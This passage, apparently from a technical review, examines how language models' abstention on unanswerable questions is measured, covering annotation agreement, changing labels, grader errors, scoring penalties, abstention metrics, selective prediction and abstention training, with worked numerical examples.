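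Tran and colleagues looked for hard questions by selecting those that reading programs tried to answer. Programs also try when the new paragraph happens to contain the answer, so this filter favours answerable questions mislabelled as unanswerable. To remove these, they labelled 200 candidates from each set by hand and chose a cut-off on the programs' confidence that discarded every answerable one among them. The remaining 5% to 6% are errors that the cut-off missed on new questions.

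### Agreement between annotators

The usual safeguard is independent annotation, in which several people label each question without seeing one another's labels. Researchers then measure agreement, often with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of questions. If each marks half of them unanswerable, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.80. If each marks 90% unanswerable, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and κ is only 0.44. So 90% agreement is much weaker evidence when nearly every question has the same label. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more.

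Once agreement has been measured, annotators usually adjudicate, meaning they discuss disputed cases and settle on a final label. Tran and colleagues gave three experts 100 supposedly unanswerable questions from each set, mixed with 20 answerable ones so that the experts couldn't assume the label. The experts first worked alone and wrote down their reasons, then read one another's reasons for the disputed questions and could change their minds.

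| Set | κ, working alone | κ, after reading reasons | Label errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from SQuAD | 0.76 | 0.95 | 10%, 6% |
| Made from HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.97 | 9%, 5% |

The experts had read one another's arguments before the higher kappas were calculated, so those kappas don't measure independent agreement. The change in the error rates matters more. Experts who work alone can mistake an unanswerable question for an answerable one, so a single round would have given error rates nearly twice as high for these sets.

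New annotators can test whether outsiders would agree with adjudicated labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this for requests to write code in *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. They tried to make some requests unanswerable by replacing the necessary documentation with similar-looking text, but that text was sometimes enough for the task. Four programmers labelled the requests separately, then discussed their disagreements to settle on one set of labels. Two others each labelled the requests without seeing the earlier results. Fleiss' kappa across the three sets of labels was 0.74, which is usually considered substantial agreement.

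Asai and Choi at first agreed on roughly 70% of their English questions. After they discussed 100 examples and settled common confusions, agreement on new questions rose above 90%. Two people sorting questions at random, in the proportions the results show, would agree about 26% of the time, so kappa rose from roughly 0.6 to at least 0.86. The rise suggests that much of the early disagreement was about the categories rather than the facts. They labelled the remaining 350 English questions individually, so most of the English results rest on questions that only one of them judged.

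A stricter approach is to discard every disputed question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) reports that this was done for SelfAware, the collection Wagner used to compare output signals. Three analysts independently judged 2,858 candidate questions, and only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable were kept. This probably removes many errors, but it also removes borderline questions, on which a model's judgement would be most informative. Even unanimous labels can be wrong. Asai and Choi started from such labels and found missed answers in 8% of the English sample, where an average page has over 100 paragraphs and several annotators can overlook the same one.

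### Labels that expire

A correct label can become wrong when someone answers the question. This happened often in mathematics in 2026. One example concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes such as the cube, in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polyhedron is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. For a cube it is 3. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most n − d for a shape with n faces in d dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. Attention then moved to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows the limit to be any polynomial in n and d, and specialists disagreed about whether it was true.

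Before November 2026, the right response to "Is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture true?" was that nobody knew. That month, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which Kalai (2026) reported on 28 November in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The right response is now "no", so a test that kept the old label would penalize a well-informed model and reward an outdated one.

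A test set can handle this by storing a history of labels for each question instead of a single label. The entry for the conjecture would list "unknown" up to November 2026 and "false" from then on, with a source for the change and the date of the latest check. A grader can then use the label that was current when the model's training data ended or, if the model can search the web, the label on the day of the test. Keeping the old labels also lets researchers reproduce earlier scores.

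FreshQA, a collection of questions about changing facts, has dated releases. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two releases to find AbstentionBench's questions with outdated answers. Researchers can compare a later pair for newer models.

An entry should also record how firmly a question has been settled. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-generated results as of 7 October 2026, has a badge for results with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without such a proof could have problems. A test set could suspend a question while experts check the answer, so that neither "unknown" nor the new answer counts as a mistake.

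A new result can narrow the possible answers to a question without settling it. For example, the collection includes a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians already knew that four colours are not enough and that seven are. The exact number is still unknown, so "unanswerable" remains the right label, but a model that gives the possibilities as five, six or seven is out of date.

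How often a label needs re-checking depends on why the answer is missing. A question about a future event can include the date its answer is expected, such as when an Olympic host will be announced. Open mathematical problems now need frequent checks. Questions about unrecorded events, such as what Shakespeare ate for breakfast, need few, because only a newly discovered document could change the label.

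### How graders recognize an abstention

The simplest grader searches a response for phrases such as "I don't know". Mason and Anand initially combined this method with a search for the expected answer to grade responses to 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The grader was only 68.8% accurate. When a model correctly objected that an invented disease was "not a real syndrome", the grader missed the abstention because the response contained none of the listed phrases. It also missed fabrications that followed a hedge.

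Their replacement first uses a program to compare answers to factual questions with the expected ones, allowing for different word forms and checking for nearby negations. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, grades the unanswerable questions and any cases the program can't settle. Mason then graded 80 of the 800 responses without seeing the automatic grades, and his grades matched 75 of them (93.8%). Of the other five automatic grades, two were too generous and three were too strict.

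This is a large improvement, but with agreement on 75 out of 80, the true rate could be anywhere from 86% to 98%. One of the study's own authors did the human check. Qwen3-4B was also one of the four models tested, so it graded some of its own responses and may have missed its own mistakes.

Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A program compares the response's embedding with those of a few standard abstentions and counts the response as an abstention if the distance is small enough. This catches paraphrases such as "I have no idea", but a good abstention may not resemble any of the standard ones. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the reply "Leopards don't have wings" corrects the false premise without mentioning ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected embedding distance for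 AbstentionBench because it can't cover such varied responses.

The researchers used a language model as a judge instead. They gave it a prompt describing suitable abstentions for several kinds of question and had it return a one-word verdict. Three of them labelled 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and discussed every case on which they disagreed. They used half of the responses to refine the judge and the other half to measure its accuracy.

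| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Precision here is the share of responses the judge marked as abstentions that really were, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge found. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest judge because it was cheap and had the highest recall. The three judges are almost equally accurate, but they make different mistakes. Based on these figures, the smallest judge mistakes about 9% of ordinary answers for abstentions, compared with about 3% for the larger Llama and 2% for GPT-4o.

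Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions. The smallest judge would correctly label 83% of those abstentions and mislabel 9% of the other responses as abstentions. The measured rate would be 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 46% for the larger Llama and 47% for GPT-4o. A difference of six or seven points between two studies could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

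The AbstentionBench judge also receives the question's label, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the label influences the verdict, a wrong label can also make the grade wrong. Comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the label would show how often this happens.

Different graders can also apply different rules. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not certain, but Shakespeare probably had bread and ale." Under Mason and Anand's rule, a hedge followed by a fabrication is incorrect. The AbstentionBench prompt counts a response as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, so its judge could count this reply as one. Each grader could agree perfectly with the people who wrote its rules, yet the two could still grade this reply differently.

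### When grader errors change the ranking of measures

Grader errors also affect comparisons between uncertainty measures. If they are unrelated to a measure's scores, they weaken its apparent performance in a predictable way. Let α be the share of responses graded as failures that were really fine, and β the share graded as fine that were really failures. If the errors within each true class are random, then

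graded AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If α + β is below 1, every measure moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so a better measure still ranks above a worse one. The order can change if the grader makes mistakes on responses that the measures score differently.

Suppose a model is asked 100 unanswerable questions. It fabricates answers to 50 and abstains on the other 50. In 38 of the abstentions it says "I don't know", and in 12 it corrects the question, for example by saying that a syndrome is not real. Two measures, A and B, each flag some of the responses as likely fabrications.

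| Responses | Number | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| "I don't know" | 38 | 6 | 2 |
| Corrections | 12 | 1 | 11 |

B could be token entropy, which might be low for a stock phrase and high for a correction worded to fit the question. For a yes/no flag, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of failures flagged and the share of good responses flagged. A flags 80% of the fabrications and 14% of the abstentions, so its AUROC is 0.83. B flags 80% and 26%, so its AUROC is 0.77.

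Now suppose a keyword grader marks all 12 corrections as fabrications and gets everything else right, so it is 88% accurate. It labels 62 responses as failures and 38 as good. A flags 41 of those failures and 6 of the good responses, and its AUROC falls to 0.75. B flags 51 of the failures and 2 of the good responses, and its AUROC rises to 0.88. B looks much better than A because it makes the same mistake as the grader. If the 12 errors had fallen randomly among the abstentions, the formula would still put A ahead, at about 0.77 to 0.72.

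Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found reversals like this in real data. They collected short answers from four Llama and Qwen models to 300 questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA. A person and a range of automatic graders, from exact matching to language models, graded the answers. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC under each set of grades. They classed the automatic graders as good, medium or bad by their F1 score against the human grades, with cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3.

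When humans graded the answers, stated confidence was the best measure for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, well ahead of semantic entropy in fourth place. Semantic entropy ranked above stated confidence when the grader was medium or bad.

| Grader | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Good automatic graders, average | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Medium automatic graders, average | 0.70 | 0.73 |
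| Bad automatic graders, average | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Under good graders, the best measure stayed near the top, with average ranks between 1.0 and 2.3 across 12 combinations of model and question set. Under bad graders, its average rank was worse than fourth in nine of the 12. Bad graders could also move the worst measure near the top. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, entropy over whole responses ranked last under human grades but had an average rank of 1.3 under bad graders.

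Some change in the ranking would be expected anyway. Each combination had only 100 responses, so the measure that ranked first under human grades probably did so partly by chance. Random grading errors also lower the highest AUROCs the most, as the formula shows. But neither effect readily explains how a measure could go from last place to nearly first. A shared bias is a more plausible explanation, since response length affects both word-overlap graders and some uncertainty scores.

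A grader's overall accuracy only roughly predicted whether it ranked the measures correctly. Among graders with F1 scores of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. All the questions had answers, so the graders judged correctness rather than abstention, but the same kind of bias can arise whenever a grader and a measure respond to the same feature of the text.

Of 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 61 used automatic graders, and only 14 of those compared the grades with human ones. Ilia and Aziz recommend having people grade a sample, then ranking the uncertainty measures once with the human grades and once with the automatic ones. In their tests, about 100 responses per combination were enough to tell good graders from bad. They advise checking a grader even if an earlier paper used it, because small changes can affect how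 well it works. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a word-overlap score called ROUGE-L was a good grader when it required an overlap of 0.1 but only a medium one when it required 0.3.

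## Abstention as a decision and how to score it

Even when a grader labels every response correctly, someone must still decide how many points to give a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Those values determine when a model should answer, and whether tuning it for a high score teaches it to abstain when uncertain or to guess.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

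p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms on both sides cancel, leaving p > t, so answering is better only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 60% confidence in its answer would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

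| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 60% sure | Average score for answering when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.50 |

The rule also covers questions that may have no answer. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a scholar having identified the composer of a minuet, and a 40% probability to its naming the right person if one has. Its chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so it should abstain at any threshold above that. The chance of correctly naming what Shakespeare ate for breakfast is practically zero, so any penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice. Without a penalty, "bread and cheese" and "no record survives" both score zero, so the scoring doesn't favor the honest reply.

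A grader can also give a full point for abstaining when the question is unanswerable. In the minuet example, abstaining would then earn 0.5 on average and answering only 0.2, even with no penalty for mistakes. This works only if the test contains enough unanswerable questions and they are correctly labeled.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which is the case t = 0. The average score for answering is p, which can't be negative, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove the slightly stronger result that abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, as long as the test-taker knows that some response will earn the point and that no abstention will.

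Suppose two models can both reliably answer the same 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 4 right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

With no penalty the guesser ranks first, although it produced 36 false answers and the other model produced none.

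Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair response that contains a fabrication. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

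The proof concerns the best strategy for a given score, so it doesn't measure how much benchmarks have influenced real models. Some experimental evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3 model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle about uncovering squares while avoiding hidden mines. When the model was rewarded only for clearing the board, it hit mines much more often in the second half of the game. By then it was often unlikely to clear the board, and a safe move alone earned nothing.

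Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, though their text misstates the penalty for 0.75 as 2, when their formula gives 3. Some human exams, including India's JEE, already work this way, as the American SAT once did. If the instructions omit the threshold, no single model can be best for everyone, because someone who can easily check an answer may welcome a guess that would be dangerous in a hospital.

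A model is behaviorally calibrated if it abstains correctly at every stated confidence threshold. A tester can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. Accuracy above 90% at a threshold of 0.9 isn't enough, since a model could reach that average by answering many easy questions along with some it is only half sure of. A sharper check uses the questions that the model answers at 0.75 but declines at 0.9. If its judgement is good, between 75% and 90% of those answers should be right.

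### Rates that an extreme policy can game

Many studies report rates instead of a single score. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, of which 40 are unanswerable, with these results:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answerable questions | 39 | 9 | 12 |
| 40 unanswerable questions | none possible | 10 | 30 |

The next table compares this model with a program that always abstains and with the same model when it must answer every question. When it must answer, the model correctly answers 3 of the 12 answerable questions it had declined.

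| Measure | Meaning | The model | Always abstains | Never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Share of unanswerable questions declined | 30/40 = 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstention precision | Share of abstentions that were warranted | 30/42 = 71% | 40% | Undefined |
| Over-abstention | Share of answerable questions declined | 12/60 = 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage | Share of all questions answered | 58/100 = 58% | 0% | 100% |
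| Selective risk | Share of answers that are wrong | 19/58 = 33% | Undefined | 58% |
| Net score, penalty 1 | Right minus wrong, per question | 0.20 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | Right minus three times wrong, per question | −0.18 | 0 | −1.32 |

Always abstaining gives perfect recall, and never abstaining gives perfect coverage and no over-abstention. Neither policy guarantees a good score on precision or selective risk, but slightly less extreme policies can. A model can reach 100% precision by declining one obviously unanswerable question and answering the rest, or zero selective risk by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

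The F1 score is 0.73 for the model and 0.57 for the program that always abstains. That is high for a program that never answers, and its score rises with the share of unanswerable questions in the test. A net score handles both extremes better. Always abstaining still beats the model when the penalty is 3, but this is fair because someone who needs 75% reliability is better off without answers that are wrong a third of the time.

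Studies also define recall differently. AbstentionBench, like the table, calculates recall over only the questions labelled unanswerable. Wen and colleagues' formula also includes answerable questions that the model answered wrongly, on the view that it should have declined those too. By their formula, the same model's recall is 30/49, or 61%.

Tjandra and colleagues illustrate the weakness of selective risk with two models that are both right on 70% of the questions they answer. One answers all 2,500 questions and the other answers ten. They propose a measure called accuracy-engagement distance instead. With C right answers, I wrong answers and D questions in all, it is

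√((I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²))

A perfect model scores 0. The model that answers everything scores 0.30, and the one that answers ten questions scores 0.71, close to the score for always abstaining.

Under this distance, one more answer improves the score on average if its chance of being right exceeds I/(I + D − C). This threshold can't be above one half, because the wrong answers are among the questions the model didn't get right. The measure is therefore unsuitable where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

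### Promised and actual error rates

A system that uses an uncertainty score to decide when to abstain can trade coverage against selective risk by moving its threshold. A risk–coverage curve shows every available combination of the two. To draw it, a researcher sorts the answers from least to most uncertain and calculates the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on.

Suppose a model's ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. Answering only the first three questions gives a risk of zero, answering the first five gives 20%, and answering all ten gives 40%. But if the first five answers all have zero entropy, no entropy threshold can select only the first three. Unless the system answers nothing, the lowest risk it can achieve is then about 17%, from answering the first six.

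Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ, which covers biomedical research, and MedicalQA, which contains medical examination questions rewritten without answer options. For each question, the model gave one answer at a low temperature, which another language model graded. The researchers then calculated semantic entropy from ten samples at a higher temperature.

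They also trained a correctness classifier for each model, a probe that uses the model's internal activations just before the answer begins to predict whether the answer will be right. Another classifier combined this prediction with semantic entropy. The table shows the results on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the average gap between the target and actual error rates, in percentage points.

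| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the classifier | AUROC of both | Gap with semantic entropy | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Phillips and colleagues plotted Qwen's scores and found that many right and wrong answers had zero semantic entropy, even though the measure's AUROC, at 0.752 to 0.884, looks good on its own. The classifier gave those same answers a range of scores, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

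Phillips and colleagues chose target error rates from 5% to 30%. For each target, they used 150 questions to find the loosest threshold that met it, then applied that threshold to 150 new questions. They call the average difference between the target and actual error rates target calibration error. This measure ignores the direction of the difference, so with a 20% target, an actual error rate of 10% is scored the same as one of 30%.

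The clearest example is Ministral on BioASQ. For target error rates of 15% or less, thresholds based on entropy or token probability let through far more errors than the target allowed, and no useful level of coverage met the target. Adding the classifier lowered the minimum error rate achievable at useful coverage and brought actual error rates closer to the targets. Averaged over all targets, the gap between actual and target rates fell only from 7.1 to 6.1 points for semantic entropy, but from 18.7 to 7.0 points for length-normalized log-probability.

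The classifier doesn't always help. In the detailed results from Phillips and colleagues, it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and that of length-normalized log-probability in 10, although they describe the improvement as consistent. For Ministral on MedicalQA, adding the classifier lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.772 to 0.628 and widened the gap from 19.6 to 53.2 points. The models answered only 17% to 23% of those questions correctly, which leaves the classifier few correct answers to learn from.

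The largest gaps on MedicalQA also need careful reading, because the researchers recorded the model's ordinary error rate whenever no threshold met the target and the system answered nothing. This rule probably explains Gemma's gap of 65.7 points with the combined score, which nearly equals the difference between the model's 82.7% error rate and the average target of 17.5%. If so, the system would have declined every question, and users would have seen no wrong answers.

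With 150 test questions, some gap would appear even for an ideal score. If a system answers 40 of them, one more mistake raises its error rate by 2.5 percentage points. All the questions had short, known answers, so the study does not show whether the classifier would recognize an unanswerable question. Training the classifier also requires labelled answers.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to decline instead of adding a threshold to a finished one. Tjandra and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama 3 8B. They calculated semantic entropy from ten responses to each of 2,000 training questions, then trained the model to decline questions with entropy above a threshold and to repeat its usual answer to the rest. No one had to grade the answers, but the method also trained the model to repeat any wrong answer it already gave consistently.

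The best-known figure from the work is a 30.1% reduction in accuracy-engagement distance, which the paper describes as a reduction in hallucination. The reduction is relative to an earlier training method that had made the model worse. Compared with the untrained model, the distance fell from 0.380 to 0.364 for full-sentence answers and from 0.467 to 0.428 for short ones. With a weaker program for grouping responses by meaning, the full-sentence distance was 0.411, worse than with no training. The distance combines wrong answers with missed right ones, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the model lost through training.

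In October 2026, Arora and colleagues rewarded abstention directly. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores c, and a wrong answer scores 0. This is the payoff rule in another form, with c = t, because multiplying that rule's scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1, t and 0. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds c.

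Ordinary reinforcement learning handled this reward badly. A small maze-solving network learned never to give up when the reward for giving up safely was 0.1, and always to give up when it was 0.3 or more. A network that rarely succeeds at first earns more reward by giving up, and once it always gives up, it makes no more attempts to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics with c = 0.4 also ended up abstaining on everything.

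Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

Because the logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, the first term heavily penalizes a policy that almost never succeeds, and the second penalizes one that almost always errs. During training, a sentence in each prompt set the level of caution, from "always attempt an answer" for c = 0 to "avoid guessing" for c = 0.8.

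On AIME competition problems, the most cautious prompt cut a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share of problems it solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since it had solved at most 20.9% before, it lost at least one in seven of its correct solutions. The method also outperformed an alternative that trained the model to state a calibrated confidence and then abstained when that confidence was below a cut-off.

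The model was still less cautious than its reward called for. The figures imply that it solved at most 17.8% of the problems, so at most 67% of its answers were right. A model that answers only when it is more than 80% sure should be right more than 80% of the time. Under the c = 0.8 reward, it earned at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would have earned by always abstaining.

The training objective may explain part of this. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of solving a problem if it tries. To maximize the formula above, it should always try if p is at least c, and otherwise try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it should try 40% of the time, although under the payoff rule it should always abstain. So the objective prevents collapse but also encourages some guesses that the reward alone would discourage.

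Results on unanswerable questions were also less impressive than they first appear. In the AbstentionBench sample, 44.7% of questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have a pooled F1 score of about 0.62, not far below the trained model's best average of 0.677. The comparison with a standard model also graded the two models differently, using an exact match for the trained model's fixed phrase and a language model for the standard model's replies. However, the benchmark puts the trained model at a disadvantage, because the model had learned to decline problems beyond its ability and these abstentions count as mistakes whenever the question has an answer.

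Minesweeper results were better on both counts. With c = 0.5, the share of boards the model cleared rose from 67.4% to 77.4%, and the share on which it made a fatal error fell from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safe play kept the model in positions from which it could still win. Caution usually has drawbacks, though. Wen and colleagues report several studies in which training on examples of abstention made models decline questions they should have answered. Gu and colleagues' training, which raised token entropy along with abstention, lowered one model's accuracy on complete questions by five points.

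### Scores of leading models in late 2026

The broadest independent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 to test factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the payoff rule with a threshold of 0.5. The questions have known answers, so an abstention means that the model lacks the knowledge, not that the question is unanswerable.

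Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Together with its net score, this means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and abstained or answered only partly on about 10%.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is 11%. Together with the net score, this implies that Carbon answered about 58.6% of the questions correctly and 4.6% wrongly, and left about 37% without a full answer. By the same formula, Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%. Applying other penalties to these results changes the ranking:

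| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 17 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 is better for someone who wants as many right answers as possible and can check them. Carbon is better for anyone whose threshold is above roughly 0.35, where the two scores cross. Either model might abstain more often if its instructions stated a harsher penalty, so the lower rows apply only to how the models behaved in this test.

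The hallucination rate alone is easy to game, since a model that always abstains gets 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the current results, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can hardly have the best factual knowledge, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong, and probably most of the test.

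Net scores have risen quickly. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The rise to 54 is more impressive because the later version dropped questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

Models can make much of that progress by knowing more rather than by abstaining better. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Anthropic's June 2026 releases, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both net score and accuracy but only 15th at avoiding hallucinations.

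Anthropic uses a similar score in its tests. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, graders marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main result was correct minus incorrect. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right and more wrong answers, and its net score was slightly lower. If the additional answers account for the whole change, slightly fewer than half of them were right. At a threshold of 0.5, those answers lower the score only slightly, but for a user who needs 75% reliability, each would lower it by about one point on average.

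## The measures compared on unanswerable questions

Any system that uses a score to decide when to abstain needs a score suited to the failure it is meant to prevent. Studies that compare uncertainty measures use three different targets:

- **An unanswerable question.** The score should flag every unanswerable question, however the model responds to it.
- **A wrong response.** The score should flag mistakes and fabrications but not right answers or justified abstentions.
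- **A justified abstention.** The score should pick out abstentions on unanswerable questions from fabrications and from needless abstentions.

A score can detect unanswerable questions perfectly and still be poor at detecting wrong responses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answerable questions right and 20 wrong. On 100 unanswerable questions, it abstains 60 times and fabricates 40 times. A score that flags exactly the unanswerable questions has an AUROC of 1 for detecting them. As a detector of wrong responses, it catches 40 of the 60 failures but also flags 60 of the 140 good responses, so its AUROC is only 0.62. It can't separate abstentions from fabrications on unanswerable questions because it gives both the same score.

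### The same scores on two targets

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, showed how much a measure's performance depends on what it is used to detect. They tested how well measures of uncertainty in Llama 2 models could detect wrong answers to trivia questions, and how well they could detect the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. They measured entropy and also counted hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in each response. The AUROCs below are for models trained on human feedback.

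| Score | Wrong answers (TriviaQA) | Unanswerable questions (SelfAware) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Hedge words | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The number of hedge words was the best measure for finding unanswerable questions, though it was useless for finding wrong trivia answers. A threshold on this number caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones.

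Part of that success probably comes from the question set. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical, and answers to such questions tend to be hedged. Wagner found that a classifier given only the words of the question, without a language model, could identify the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. Hedge words may be a weaker sign that a question is unanswerable when the question looks ordinary.

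Combining several signals from repeated samples doesn't remove the difficulty. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for such a combination across seven benchmarks, but only 0.56 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions.

### Token entropy against stated confidence

Mason and Anand tested four models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, for a total of 800 responses. The answerable questions covered 80 ordinary facts and 20 surprising ones, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings. The unanswerable questions came in four groups of 25: invented people or papers, invented historical events, future or private matters, and invented citations.

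The study's two best-known results measure different things. The main text links token entropy's AUROC of 0.757 to correctness, but the appendix describes a classification of questions as knowable or unknowable. The figure is therefore the chance that a random unanswerable question gets a higher-entropy response than a random answerable one. The AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the two results doesn't show that entropy is better than stated confidence at detecting unanswerable questions or at predicting correctness.

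Stated confidence does worse than guessing here, but treating high confidence as a warning would give AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72. That rule would be risky elsewhere, because the unanswerable questions were designed to trigger fabrications. On ordinary questions with one right answer, Goloburda and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's stated confidence predicted its errors very well.

Another part of the experiment did test entropy on wrong responses. Before any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Mason and Anand calculated how much accuracy would rise if a reviewer checked a limited share of the responses and replaced the fabrications with abstentions.

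| Share checked | Chosen by length | Chosen by token entropy | Entropy plus a citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

By these figures, a reviewer who checked 240 responses chosen by entropy would catch about 115 of the 194 bad ones, compared with about 94 if the responses were chosen by length and about 58 if they were chosen at random. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but only modestly better than word count.

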